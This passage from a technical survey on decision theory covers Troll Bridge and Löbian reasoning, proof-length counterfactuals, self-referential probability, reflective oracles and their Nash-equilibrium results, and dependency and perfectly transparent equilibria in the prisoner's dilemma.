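2. The agent crosses only if PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets +10".
3. Together with *B*, this lets PA prove that the agent does not cross.
4. PA can also check that the agent's search succeeded, so it proves that the agent crosses.
5. PA is therefore inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge. The agent gets −10.
6. So if PA proves *B*, then *B* is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves *B*.

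The agent finds the proof of *B*, compares −10 with 0, and stays.

The level method gives the same answer. At level 0, where PA counts as inconsistent, every boxed sentence is true, so the agent crosses and gets −10. At every higher level it stays, because crossing did not yield +10 at level 0. So *B* is true at every level, and PA proves it.

The chicken rule doesn't help because it never applies. The agent crosses at level 0, so PA doesn't prove that the agent stays. Searching for the highest payoff first doesn't help either, because PA cannot prove that crossing pays +10. In the five-and-ten problem, the bad conditional was true only because the agent did not take the $10. Here, PA does not rule out a situation in which the agent crosses, and in that situation the bridge blows up.

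Demski objects that the agent is certain the bridge would blow up if it crossed, when it ought to be unsure. The agent also reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. Demski accepts its decision not to cross, because an agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove its own logic consistent, and so cannot prove that the bridge is safe. One reader argued that the result depends on what the agent does when its search fails. Demski replied that it would be worrying if an agent's good sense depended on that detail, and that the troll's rule can be changed to suit the agent.

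### An agent that can weigh the risk

A probabilistic agent ought to do better, because it can cross without being certain that the bridge is safe. The agent in Demski's second version gives probability 1 to everything PA proves and 0 to everything PA refutes. If it gives either act probability 0, it does that act. This is the chicken rule again, and it keeps the agent from ever having to divide by zero. Otherwise the agent does the act with the higher expected payoff, and stays if the payoffs are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it gave crossing probability 0.

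1. Suppose PA proves *B*, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of *B*, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying.
3. It therefore did not cross for the higher expected payoff. It must have crossed because it gave crossing probability 0.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So □*B* → *B*, and by Löb's theorem PA proves *B*.

The agent now stays however small the risk is, because it isn't weighing the risk at all. It would give up the chance of +10 to avoid losing even 0.000001 in the explosion. The second version is more damaging than the first because this agent makes a bad choice, while the first agent had a defensible reason to stay.

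Forcing the agent to cross at random occasionally, so that it can see the bridge is safe, does not obviously help. Demski argues that random exploration is close to the chicken rule, under which an agent does any act it has proved it won't do. An agent could extend this rule to acts with probability 0, or to acts with probability below some small ε, and doing each act at random with probability ε is only slightly different. Crossing at random isn't crossing for a good reason, so the troll can still blow up the bridge, and much the same proof applies. Demski says that a learning agent built on a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time and then stop when it finds the proof.

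An agent that learns only from rewards and does no logical reasoning can avoid the problem. If it starts out confident that crossing is good, it crosses, gets +10 and keeps crossing. A troll could stop even this agent by also punishing any crossing that isn't justified by a record of safe crossings. But nobody could cross such a bridge safely, so failing to cross it wouldn't show a flaw in the agent's reasoning. In the original problem, it seems that the agent could cross safely.

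### Short proofs as a test

Troll Bridge began as a counterexample to a conjecture by Scott Garrabrant. He proposed that ψ is a genuine counterfactual consequence of φ if the shortest proof of φ → ψ is much shorter than the shortest proof of φ → ¬ψ. He deliberately left "genuine" and "much shorter" informal.

The idea works well in simple cases. Suppose an agent takes the $10 after a long deliberation. The code of U() gives a short proof of the sensible conditional, "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5". The conditional "if the agent takes the $5, it does not get $5" needs a longer proof, because one must first prove that the agent doesn't take the $5, which may mean following the whole deliberation.

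Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* uses a world with the same structure as Troll Bridge. Act 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, and act 2 pays 5. The agent does act 1 if PA proves "if I do act 1, I get 10", and otherwise does act 2. By the same reasoning as before, PA proves that if the agent does act 1, it gets 0. PA does not prove that if the agent does act 1, it gets something other than 0, because PA cannot prove its own consistency, and if PA is inconsistent, the agent does act 1 and gets 0. Since only the first conditional has a proof, the conjecture implies that the agent would get 0 if it did act 1. Intuitively, it would get 10, since doing act 1 would not make PA inconsistent.

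The counterexample works even though both proofs exist. If the agent considers only proofs up to length *n*, the proof of the wrong conditional has a length of roughly log *n*. PA also has a proof of "if the agent does act 1, it gets 10", which traces the agent's computation and shows that it does act 2. But that proof must be longer than *n*, or the agent would have found it and done act 1.

Eisenstat traces the error to the step from "the agent does act 1" to "its search for a proof succeeded". The search causes the act, so this step goes from an effect to its cause. The inference is logically valid, but it is not how we reason about what an act would lead to. The "do" operator prevents this kind of inference by cutting a variable's links to its causes, but proofs contain no such links.

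*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to save the idea by changing the starting assumptions. It assumes both that PA is consistent and that the agent does act 1. These assumptions contradict each other, but showing this takes a long proof. A short proof derives a payoff of 10 from them. The known proof of a payoff of 0 has to go through Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and is longer, so comparing proof lengths now gives the right answer. Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version too. The post *Counterfactual Induction* later built proof lengths into a variant of a logical inductor, which gives well-defined answers about impossible situations, though such answers can still be wrong, as they were in Eisenstat's first example.

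### Separating counterfactuals from conditional beliefs

Some readers see nothing wrong with how the agent reasons in Troll Bridge. One argued that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so it must have proved that it is consistent, so it is inconsistent and the bridge blows up. Demski accepts this summary and agrees that the reasoning isn't obviously mad. But he compares it to the reasoning of a chess player who rejects a move because only a bad player would make it, and a bad player would go on to bungle the rest of the game. The player has to work out where the move leads before judging it. Otherwise, the move might look bad only because the player never makes it.

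This defence has some force for the agent that acts only on proofs, which has good reason to distrust any decision it makes to cross. It is much weaker for the probabilistic agent, which could have crossed as a calculated risk.

Troll Bridge may also be too contrived to decide anything, although a problem doesn't have to be common to count against a definition of counterfactuals. Demski doesn't claim that such cases are common, and he allows that the problem may be too hard, so that we have to accept that agents will be vulnerable to this kind of reasoning. Without the chicken rule, however, the agent is open to ordinary spurious proofs, which are much more common than cases like Troll Bridge. A better response would need some other way to exclude those proofs.

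Demski also compares Troll Bridge with a case in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, and EDT seems to advise against smoking. Inconsistent logic corresponds to the lesion, crossing to smoking, and the explosion to cancer. Demski concludes that a proof-searching agent is essentially an EDT agent, because both evaluate an act by adding it to what they know and seeing what follows.

Eisenstat took Troll Bridge as an argument for CDT, in a broad sense that covers any theory whose counterfactuals are separate from its conditional beliefs. If the two are separate, a proof of "if I cross, I get −10" doesn't settle what the agent thinks would happen if it crossed. The agent might still cross, so the proof that relies on its staying away fails. Demski long resisted this argument because nobody could tell him which counterfactuals were correct. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021),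 he says he came to think the question was a mistake.

He calls his answer the subjective theory of counterfactuals and models it on probability theory. The axioms of probability require only that a person's probabilities be consistent with one another, so they leave open how likely rain is. Similarly, an agent could hold a wide range of counterfactual beliefs as long as they met a few conditions. One condition is that if an agent believes *A* would follow from *B*, and *B* is true, then *A* must be true. The agent can therefore test a belief about what would follow from an act by doing it.

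That condition alone is too weak, because it would let an agent two-box in Newcomb's problem. Demski separately argues that an agent's counterfactual expectations should match its conditional ones, because otherwise it will accept a set of bets that guarantees it a loss. But an agent that calculates its counterfactual expectations from its conditional ones is using EDT, and fails on Troll Bridge.

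He proposes that the two expectations should agree in the real situation but may differ in situations the agent only supposes. For example, an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations might both be +10 for crossing and 0 for staying. The Löbian argument begins by supposing that PA proves *B*. Under that supposition, the agent's conditional expectation for crossing falls to −10, but its counterfactual expectation can stay at +10. The agent then crosses because crossing looks good, so the troll leaves the bridge alone and *B* is false. PA therefore can't derive *B* from □*B*, and Löb's theorem no longer applies. Since PA then has no proof of *B*, the conditional expectation can also stay at +10, and the two agree in the real situation.

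Demski argues that a troll that blew up the bridge whenever an agent's two expectations differed would punish everyone who decides differently from EDT. EDT agents don't cross, so nobody facing this troll should cross, and the problem would no longer be a dilemma.

The example shows that an agent could pass Troll Bridge without ignoring proofs, but it assumes that the counterfactual expectation is +10. Demski wants conditions that make the two kinds of expectation converge as the agent learns, without letting a proof that crossing is bad directly lower the counterfactual expectation. He had not constructed a theory that does this when he wrote the post.

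## Probabilities that refer to themselves, and reflective oracles

An agent that assigns probabilities can give intermediate answers to questions about itself, whereas a proof-searching agent either finds a proof or does not. But a version of the liar paradox also arises for probabilities. Consider the sentence "My probability for this sentence is below 1/2", and suppose that the agent knows its own probabilities. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability the agent ought to assign to the sentence if its actual probability is *x*. If *x* is below 1/2, the sentence is true and *f*(*x*) is 1; otherwise, the sentence is false and *f*(*x*) is 0. No *x* satisfies *f*(*x*) = *x*, so *f* has no fixed point.

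### Two fixed-point theorems

The trouble comes from the jump at 1/2. Suppose instead that a machine measures the agent's probability *x* that a coin will land heads, then weights the coin so that it lands heads with probability 1 − *x*². The agent is right if *x* = 1 − *x*², which holds at about *x* = 0.618. As *x* rises from 0 to 1, 1 − *x*² falls continuously from 1 to 0, so the two must be equal somewhere.

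Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to many probabilities at once. Let *K* be a non-empty set of points in *n*-dimensional space that is compact (bounded and containing its boundary) and convex (containing the line segment between any two of its points). If *f* is a continuous function from *K* to *K*, then *f*(*x*) = *x* for some *x* in *K*. The ways of assigning probabilities to *n* sentences form such a set, the cube [0, 1]ⁿ. So some assignment is consistent even if each of the agent's probabilities affects what all the others should be, provided the dependence is continuous.

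Kakutani's theorem can deal with jumps. It replaces *f* with a function *F* that takes each point of *K* to a set of points, and it requires two things:

- *F*(*x*) is a non-empty convex subset of *K* for every *x*.
- *F* has a closed graph: if *xₙ* → *x* and *yₙ* → *y*, and each *yₙ* is in *F*(*xₙ*), then *y* is in *F*(*x*).

Then *x* ∈ *F*(*x*) for some *x*. For the paradoxical sentence, *F*(*x*) is {1} when *x* < 1/2 and {0} when *x* > 1/2. Since *F* has a closed graph, *F*(1/2) contains both 0 and 1, and since *F*(1/2) is convex, it also contains everything between them. So *F*(1/2) = [0, 1], and 1/2 is a fixed point.

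This works only because every value counts as correct at 1/2, and the theorem leaves open what that means for an agent. Of the two main proposals, one makes the agent slightly unsure of its own probabilities, and the other makes the answers to some questions random.

### A language that describes its own probabilities

Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem shows that an expressive language cannot contain its own truth predicate, since it could then state the liar paradox. One response is a hierarchy of languages, each describing truth in the one below. Another is to let some sentences be neither true nor false, but then many useful sentences also lose their truth values. *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, takes a third approach, which gives a language a symbol for its own probability function. The Machine Intelligence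 Research Institute (MIRI) announced this approach in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013).

*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* goes through the construction. A model is an interpretation of the language that makes every sentence definitely true or false. A function *P* from sentences to numbers is coherent if *P*(φ) is the total weight of the models in which φ is true, for some way of distributing a weight of 1 over the models. We then add a symbol for *P* to the language, so that a sentence can mention *P*('φ'), the probability of the sentence φ. Ideally, for every φ and all rational numbers *a* and *b*, *P* would satisfy:

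*a* < *P*(φ) < *b* ⇔ *P*(*a* < *P*('φ') < *b*) = 1

In words, φ's probability lies between *a* and *b* exactly when the agent is certain that it does. No coherent *P* can satisfy this. Let *G* be a sentence equivalent to *P*('G') < 1. If *P*(*G*) < 1, the agent is certain that *P*('G') < 1, so it is certain of *G*, and *P*(*G*) = 1. If *P*(*G*) = 1, the agent is certain that *P*('G') < 1, so *P*(*G*) < 1 by the right-to-left direction.

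Christiano and his co-authors therefore keep only the left-to-right direction:

*a* < *P*(φ) < *b* ⇒ *P*(*a* < *P*('φ') < *b*) = 1

Now let *G* be equivalent to *P*('G') < 1/2. If *P*(*G*) were above 1/2, the agent would be certain of that and give *G* probability 0. If it were below 1/2, the agent would be certain of that and give *G* probability 1. So *P*(*G*) is exactly 1/2. For every interval around 1/2, such as 0.499 to 0.501, the principle makes the agent certain that *P*('G') lies inside it. But the agent remains uncertain whether *P*('G') is below 1/2, and gives that probability 1/2.

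That is why the error is infinitesimal. In the models where *P*('G') is below 1/2, it is still above 1/2 − 1/*n* for every ordinary whole number *n*, and no ordinary real number fits that description. Yudkowsky, introducing the result in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, uses a threshold of 30%. The agent then thinks there is about a 30% chance that its probability is a tiny bit under 0.3 and a 70% chance that it is a tiny bit over. (Strictly, it could also be exactly 0.3.)

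The existence proof uses an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem. The coherent functions that assign probability 1 to a given theory's axioms form a convex, compact set. For each function *P* in this set, let *F*(*P*) be the set of those functions that assign probability 1 to everything the principle requires about *P*'s values. A fixed point assigns probability 1 to everything the principle requires about its own values.

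Requiring the other direction as well would break the closed-graph condition. Suppose a sequence of functions assigns *G* probabilities that rise towards 1/2 without reaching it. An agent that knew each probability exactly would be certain that it was below 1/2, and would still be certain of this in the limit, where the probability is exactly 1/2. Although the one-way principle permits that certainty, the two-way principle forbids it, so its graph is not closed.

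The proof does not provide a way to compute *P*. *P* also cannot assign probability 1 to the general statement that it satisfies the principle, because that would lead to a contradiction. In *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore instead builds on Saul Kripke's theory of truth, which allows some sentences to be neither true nor false. Campbell-Moore uses a truth predicate to state the principle that an agent knows its own probabilities, so the principle applies only when a statement about those probabilities is true.

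An agent with consistent probabilities can still make bad decisions. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* constructed a new version of the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent rejects the better option because of what it believes would follow from taking it. Let *G* be a sentence equivalent to *P*('G') < 0.1, so that *P*(*G*) is 0.1. Option A pays 10 if *G* is false and nothing if it is true, so its expected payoff is 9. Option B pays 5. But the reflection principle apparently permits an agent that is sure to take B, gives taking A an infinitesimal probability, and gives *G* a probability above 1/2 conditional on taking A. This agent expects less than 5 from A, so it takes B.

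Another commenter had found similar cases and traced them to a gap in the principle, which may not hold when we suppose that the agent takes an act it does not actually take. Strengthening the principle to cover such acts is hard. If the agent's self-knowledge were also accurate in the imagined situation where it takes A, it would know there that A was not its best option, and so would not take it.

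### An oracle for programs that call it

In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) apply the same kind of fixed point to programs instead of sentences. Two programs that run each other never finish, and a halting oracle does not solve this, because in general it cannot predict programs that use the same oracle. A reflective oracle can answer questions about programs that call it.

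The programs may flip coins of any rational bias and may call the oracle *O*. A query is a pair (*M*, *p*) of a program and a rational number between 0 and 1, and it roughly asks whether *M* returns 1 with probability greater than *p*. If *M* is certain to halt and return 0 or 1, the oracle is reflective on the query when it meets these conditions:

- If *M* returns 1 with probability greater than *p*, then *O*(*M*, *p*) = 1 for certain.
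- If *M* returns 1 with probability less than *p*, then *O*(*M*, *p*) = 0 for certain.

If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random. Separate calls are independent, even when the query is the same.

If *M* might run forever, the second condition applies only when *M* returns 0 with probability greater than 1 − *p*. Suppose *M* returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never halts. The oracle must answer 1 for thresholds below 0.3 and 0 for thresholds above 0.5, and either answer is allowed in between.

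Suppose a program *M* returns 1 − *O*(*M*, 1/2). It queries the oracle on whether *M* is more likely to return 1 than 0, then returns the opposite of the oracle's answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability *r*, then *M* returns 1 with probability 1 − *r*.

1. If 1 − *r* is above 1/2, the oracle must answer 1. Then *r* = 1, and 1 − *r* is 0.
2. If 1 − *r* is below 1/2, the oracle must answer 0. Then *r* = 0, and 1 − *r* is 1.
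3. Both cases are contradictory, so 1 − *r* = 1/2 and *r* = 1/2.

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query with a fair coin flip. For another threshold *p* between 0 and 1, the same argument gives *r* = 1 − *p*.

To prove that a reflective oracle exists, Fallenstein and colleagues assign two kinds of number. Let *q*(*M*, *p*) be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query, and *e*(*M*) the probability that *M* returns 1. The function *F* takes any such assignment to the set of assignments that correct it in these ways:

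- The new *q*(*M*, *p*) is 1 if the old *e*(*M*) is above *p*, 0 if it is below *p*, and anything from 0 to 1 if they are equal.
- The new *e*(*M*) comes from one step of the program. If *M* halts, it is the output. If *M* does an ordinary computation, it is the old *e* of the program's next state. If *M* flips a coin or calls the oracle, it is the average of the old *e* over the two possible next states, with weights given by the coin's bias or by the old *q*.

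These sets are non-empty and convex, and the graph is closed, so there is a fixed point. Its values of *q* define the oracle. The construction follows programs one step at a time, so it doesn't need to run them to the end. The fixed point also gives each program a single threshold *e*(*M*), below which the oracle answers 1 and above which it answers 0. For the example program that may not halt, this threshold lies from 0.3 to 0.5, and we can use it as the program's completed probability of returning 1.

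This proof does not construct an oracle either, but *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) constructs one by search. At stage *k*, the algorithm guesses the oracle's probabilities for the first *k* queries, in multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. It checks the guesses by running the programs for at most *k* steps, then refines them or backtracks. The guesses converge to a reflective oracle, so that oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of estimates that approaches the right answer but may never be able to tell how close it is.

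Reflective oracles therefore cannot serve as halting oracles. A program that could decide halting could calculate the limit-computable oracle's answer about the program itself, to within 1/3, and then do the opposite. Because the program would act deterministically, the oracle would have to give a definite, correct answer about it, but any definite answer would be wrong.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match and the second wins if they differ. As in rock-paper-scissors, two deterministic players cannot both predict each other and respond optimally.

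Fallenstein and colleagues describe a CDT agent that can play such games without treating the other player as special. Its model of the world is a program that may contain other agents. To evaluate an act, the agent substitutes that act for its own output and leaves the rest of the program unchanged. Let *u*(1) and *u*(0) be the resulting utilities of its two acts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program *E* that returns 1 with probability (*u*(1) − *u*(0) + 1)/2, calls *O*(*E*, 1/2), and takes the act whose number the oracle returns. The overall probability that *E* returns 1 is above 1/2 exactly when act 1 has the higher expected utility. Agents inside the model also make one oracle call each, so evaluating the model does not loop forever.

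Suppose both players are such agents, a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and act 1 is heads. Let *a* and *b* be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads. For the first player, heads is worth *b* and tails 1 − *b*, so *E* returns 1 with probability *b*. For the second, heads is worth 1 − *a* and tails *a*, so its version of *E* returns 1 with probability 1 − *a*.

1. If *b* is above 1/2, the first player chooses heads, so *a* = 1. The second player then chooses tails, so *b* = 0.
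2. If *b* is below 1/2, the first player chooses tails, so *a* = 0. The second player then chooses heads, so *b* = 1.
3. So *b* = 1/2, and by the same reasoning about the second player, *a* = 1/2.

This is the game's only Nash equilibrium. The randomness comes from the oracle, and neither program contains an instruction to randomise. In any finite game with rational payoffs, agents of this kind that share a reflective oracle play a Nash equilibrium, and for each Nash equilibrium some reflective oracle makes them play it. Conversely, given a finite set of queries about programs that call the oracle only on one another, and only a limited number of times, Fallenstein and colleagues build a game whose Nash equilibria give suitable answers.

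### Beliefs wide enough to contain the other player

The agents discussed so far knew each other's programs. A Bayesian player usually has to start with a probability distribution over the strategies its opponent might be using, and learn from how the opponent plays. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that the players of an infinitely repeated game eventually play something close to a Nash equilibrium if each maximises expected payoff and gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. Beliefs that meet the second condition contain a "grain of truth". The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses of players whose beliefs are probability distributions over that class.

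Leike and colleagues give a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Strategy *t* cooperates until round *t* or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. The class contains one such strategy for each *t*, plus one that never defects first. A player that believes its opponent uses a strategy from this class should cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon, and then defect forever, which is also a strategy in the class. But if we add tit for tat, the best response is no longer always in the class. Predicting every member of a class usually takes more computing power than any member has, so the predictor is outside the class.

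A reflective oracle removes this obstacle, in three steps:

1. List every probabilistic program that can call one fixed reflective oracle. A program that may never halt does not define a complete strategy, but the oracle's thresholds fill in the missing probabilities.
2. Combine all these strategies into one mixture, with a positive weight on each. A program with access to the oracle can compute this mixture, so it is on the list.
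3. Find the best response to the mixture. A program can compare two acts with a single query at threshold 1/2, and the oracle's answer settles ties. So the best response is on the list too.

The list includes every computable strategy. Leike and colleagues also consider players that do not know the rules of the game. A Bayesian player may then avoid an act because it starts with the false belief that the act is dangerous, and so never learn otherwise. Their players therefore use Thompson sampling: they pick one hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs, act optimally under it for a while, and then pick again. For any ε above 0, the probability that each player is within ε of its best response approaches 1 over time.

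Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, point out that this did not fully settle Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerned ordinary Bayesian players in a known game. They construct the required mixture explicitly and prove that such players come to play approximately as they would in a Nash equilibrium. In repeated matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round end up choosing each side about half the time. This is surprising because a Bayesian player always has a best response that doesn't randomise.

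Earlier impossibility theorems seemed to rule out such a result. One, by John Nachbar, assumes that for every random strategy in the class, the class also has a deterministic strategy that only picks acts the random one plays with more than some fixed probability. The reflective-oracle class doesn't meet this condition. With the programs numbered, it contains a strategy that in round *t* queries the oracle about what program *t* would do there and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is some program *t*, so in round *t* it picks an act that the opposing strategy never takes. Another theorem, by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, covers games with a small random real number added to each payoff, so that players are almost never exactly indifferent and have no reason to randomise. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this theorem because their class is countable and excludes most such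 perturbations.

Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so some of the strategies that converge in every computable game are too. Other reflective oracles are not limit-computable, because any probability distribution over sequences is computable given some reflective oracle. Limit-computability is much weaker than having a usable algorithm, because a player that stops the calculation early may act on the wrong answer without any warning.

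Wyeth and colleagues also apply the construction to Self-AIXI, an idealised learner that predicts its own future moves instead of planning them. Earlier work on Self-AIXI assumed that the agent's real strategy was among those it considered possible for itself. This assumption holds for the reflective-oracle class.

### Which equilibrium, and which counterfactual

Suppose two players win 1 each if they both choose left, win 0.1 each if they both choose right, and otherwise get nothing. "Both left" and "both right" are each Nash equilibria, so some reflective oracle produces each. An agent whose oracle produces "both right" is certain that the other player will choose right, and correctly chooses right itself. Neither player has a reason to prefer this oracle, but the definition allows it because it requires only that the oracle's answers be consistent. Picking the best fixed point would take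 a further rule.

The agents also need to share an oracle. If one used an oracle on which both go left and the other used an oracle on which both go right, each would confidently mispredict the other. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that all players share one. They think the assumption is more reasonable for a single agent that predicts itself, and perhaps for members of a common culture.

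The programs can sometimes be written so that only one answer is consistent. Suppose two programs each use the oracle to sample what the other does, and cooperate with the same probability. Any shared probability is consistent. Now let each cooperate outright with a small probability ε and otherwise copy the other's probability. If both cooperate with probability *x*, then *x* = ε + (1 − ε)*x*, which has only the solution *x* = 1. This is the oracle counterpart of Oesterheld's program that simulates its opponent. The problem can return with a more ambitious design. *Reflective oracles and superationality* describes an agent that does well against a program that always cooperates, but when it meets its copy, mutual defection is among the oracle's possible answers. The post proposes that each agent accept only certain outcomes, chosen so that two copies end up with one that neither could improve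 on without hurting the other.

The CDT agents of Fallenstein and colleagues defect against a copy in the prisoner's dilemma whichever reflective oracle is selected, because a CDT agent expects a higher payoff from defecting however likely the copy is to cooperate. The agents predict each other perfectly and, with the payoffs used earlier, get 1 each.

They defect because each replaces only its own output when it evaluates an act. If the designer had replaced both outputs, the agent would have compared 3 with 1 and cooperated, and the oracle could have evaluated that model just as easily. But the designer would have needed to know which outputs vary together, and the oracle doesn't provide that information.

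Repeating the game doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), notes that constant defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so whether two Thompson-sampling players end up cooperating depends on their initial beliefs and on chance. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles with agents that treat their own actions as evidence about similar agents. These agents can cooperate with a copy even in a single round.

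## Equilibria between agents whose choices are evidence about each other

In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing its act while the other players' acts stayed the same. *Two Notions of Best Response* calls an act that passes this test a causal best response. The test for an evidential best response treats the player's act as possible evidence about what the others will do, so the player's expectations about them can vary with the act it is considering. Several equilibrium concepts use this second test or a similar one, and under them cooperation can be rational in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

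### Dependency equilibria

Suppose a player expects the other player to cooperate with probability 0.9 if she cooperates and with probability 0.1 if she defects. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and defecting has an expected payoff of 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, so she cooperates.

More generally, let *q* be the probability that the other cooperates if the player does, and *r* the probability that the other cooperates if the player defects. Cooperating is worth 3*q* and defecting is worth 5*r* + (1 − *r*) = 1 + 4*r*, so cooperating is better when 3*q* > 1 + 4*r*. This is equivalent to 3(*q* − *r*) > 1 + *r*, so *q* must exceed *r* by more than 1/3. If the two acts are independent, *q* equals *r* and the condition never holds.

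Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, uses conditional expectations like these to define an equilibrium. Let *p* be a joint probability distribution over the two players' acts, and let *u*(*a*, *b*) be the first player's payoff when it does *a* and the other does *b*. In a dependency equilibrium, the first player's acts satisfy

Σ_b *p*(*b* | *a*) *u*(*a*, *b*) ≥ Σ_b *p*(*b* | *a*′) *u*(*a*′, *b*)

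for every act *a* that has positive probability and every alternative *a*′. The second player's acts satisfy the corresponding condition. In other words, each player does only what has the highest expected payoff conditional on doing it.

The beliefs in the example do not form an equilibrium. If both players hold them, the joint distribution assigns probability 0.45 to mutual cooperation, 0.45 to mutual defection and 0.05 to each mismatched pair. Each player therefore defects half the time, even though defecting is worth less than cooperating.

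One way to get an equilibrium is to make the two acts equally good, so that 3*q* = 1 + 4*r*. The following distribution does this:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2/7 | 1/7 |
| **Defect** | 1/7 | 3/7 |

The other player cooperates with probability 2/3 if the first does and 1/4 if it does not, and either act is worth 2.

Another way is for both players to cooperate with certainty. Probabilities conditional on defecting are then 0/0, so Spohn treats such a distribution as the limit of a sequence of distributions in which every pair of acts has positive probability. For example, let mutual defection have probability ε, each mismatched pair ε², and mutual cooperation the rest. As ε shrinks, the probability that one player defects given that the other does approaches 1. In the limit, defecting has an expected payoff of 1 and cooperating has 3, so mutual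 cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

Robert Aumann's correlated equilibria, from 1974, also let the players' acts vary together, but they don't produce this result. In a correlated equilibrium, a device draws a combination of acts at random, each player learns only its own part, and no player gains by disobeying if the others obey. When a player considers disobeying, it still holds the others' acts fixed, so mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma.

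Every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. Spohn shows that the same is true of any pair of acts that gives both players at least as much as some Nash equilibrium does. The proof uses a sequence in which the players almost always do that pair and otherwise play the Nash equilibrium. Doing anything else is then evidence that the other player is playing the Nash equilibrium, against which no act earns more than the Nash payoff.

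The definition also allows some very bad equilibria. In matching pennies, where the first player wins if the two choices match, the players might both choose heads half the time and both choose tails the other half. The first player then always wins. The second expects to lose whichever side it chooses, so neither choice looks better to it.

### A common cause of both choices

Spohn admits that dependency equilibria seem to be "causal nonsense", since the players choose separately and neither act can influence the other. He replies that two acts can also be correlated because they have a common cause. But a common cause cannot be enough to justify taking the correlation into account when choosing. Nozick's fatal gene causes both scholarship and early death, yet the son should still become an academic.

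Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, deals with this by separating a decision from the act that carries it out. He compares two imaginary stories in which smoking itself is harmless:

- A gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Someone who has the desire should smoke, because abstaining would not remove the gene.
- The desire to smoke causes cancer directly. A rational person should not have the desire, and so should not smoke.

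Spohn thinks Newcomb's problem resembles the second story. The decision to one-box causes both the act and the prediction, so even a CDT agent should decide to one-box.

The argument works best in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers $10,000 to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the next day. The toxin will make them ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks the intention, and the money does not depend on whether they drink. Someone who leaves the decision until the next day has no reason to drink. But a firm decision made before midnight causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, and $10,000 is worth a few hours of illness.

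In Newcomb's problem, the agent usually starts to deliberate after the prediction has been made. Spohn suggests that the agent may have been committed to one-boxing all along and merely discovers this by deliberating. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account.

The prisoner's dilemma is harder still, because neither player's decision causes the other's. Two copies of a program have a common cause, whoever copied it, but that cause is upstream of both decisions, like the smoking gene. If aliens happened to write the same program, there might be no common cause. Spohn also says players are free to break the entanglement between their decisions, in which case they defect. But if one player can break it while the other still cooperates, the defector gets 5.

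### Predictions that would have been different

*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) assumes the dependence rather than deriving it from a cause. The players act once, without randomising, and no player is indifferent between any two outcomes. Each player is rational and predicts the others correctly in every possible world, so if a player had chosen differently, the others would have predicted that choice instead.

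Fourny calls the solution the perfectly transparent equilibrium. To find it, we work out the highest payoff that each player can guarantee itself and delete every outcome that gives some player less. We then repeat this with the outcomes that remain, until at most one is left. In the prisoner's dilemma, this takes two rounds:

1. Defecting guarantees at least 1, while cooperating guarantees only 0. We delete the two mismatched outcomes, because each gives one player 0.
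2. Cooperating now guarantees 3 and defecting guarantees only 1. We delete mutual defection, which leaves mutual cooperation.

In symmetric games, the result agrees with what Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality in 1983. Superrational players know that they will all reason their way to the same act, so they choose the act that is best if everyone does it. Fourny's procedure also covers asymmetric games, such as this one:

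| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| **Middle** | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

Bottom is the row player's best act whatever the column player does, so the only Nash equilibrium is bottom right, with payoffs (5, 6). In the first round of deletion, the row player can guarantee 5 with Bottom and the column player can guarantee 3 with Right, which leaves three outcomes: (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6). Among these, Top guarantees the row player 6 and Left guarantees the column player 8, so only (6, 8) survives the second round. The row player would get 7 by playing Bottom against Left, but it does not try this because the column player would have foreseen Bottom and not chosen Left.

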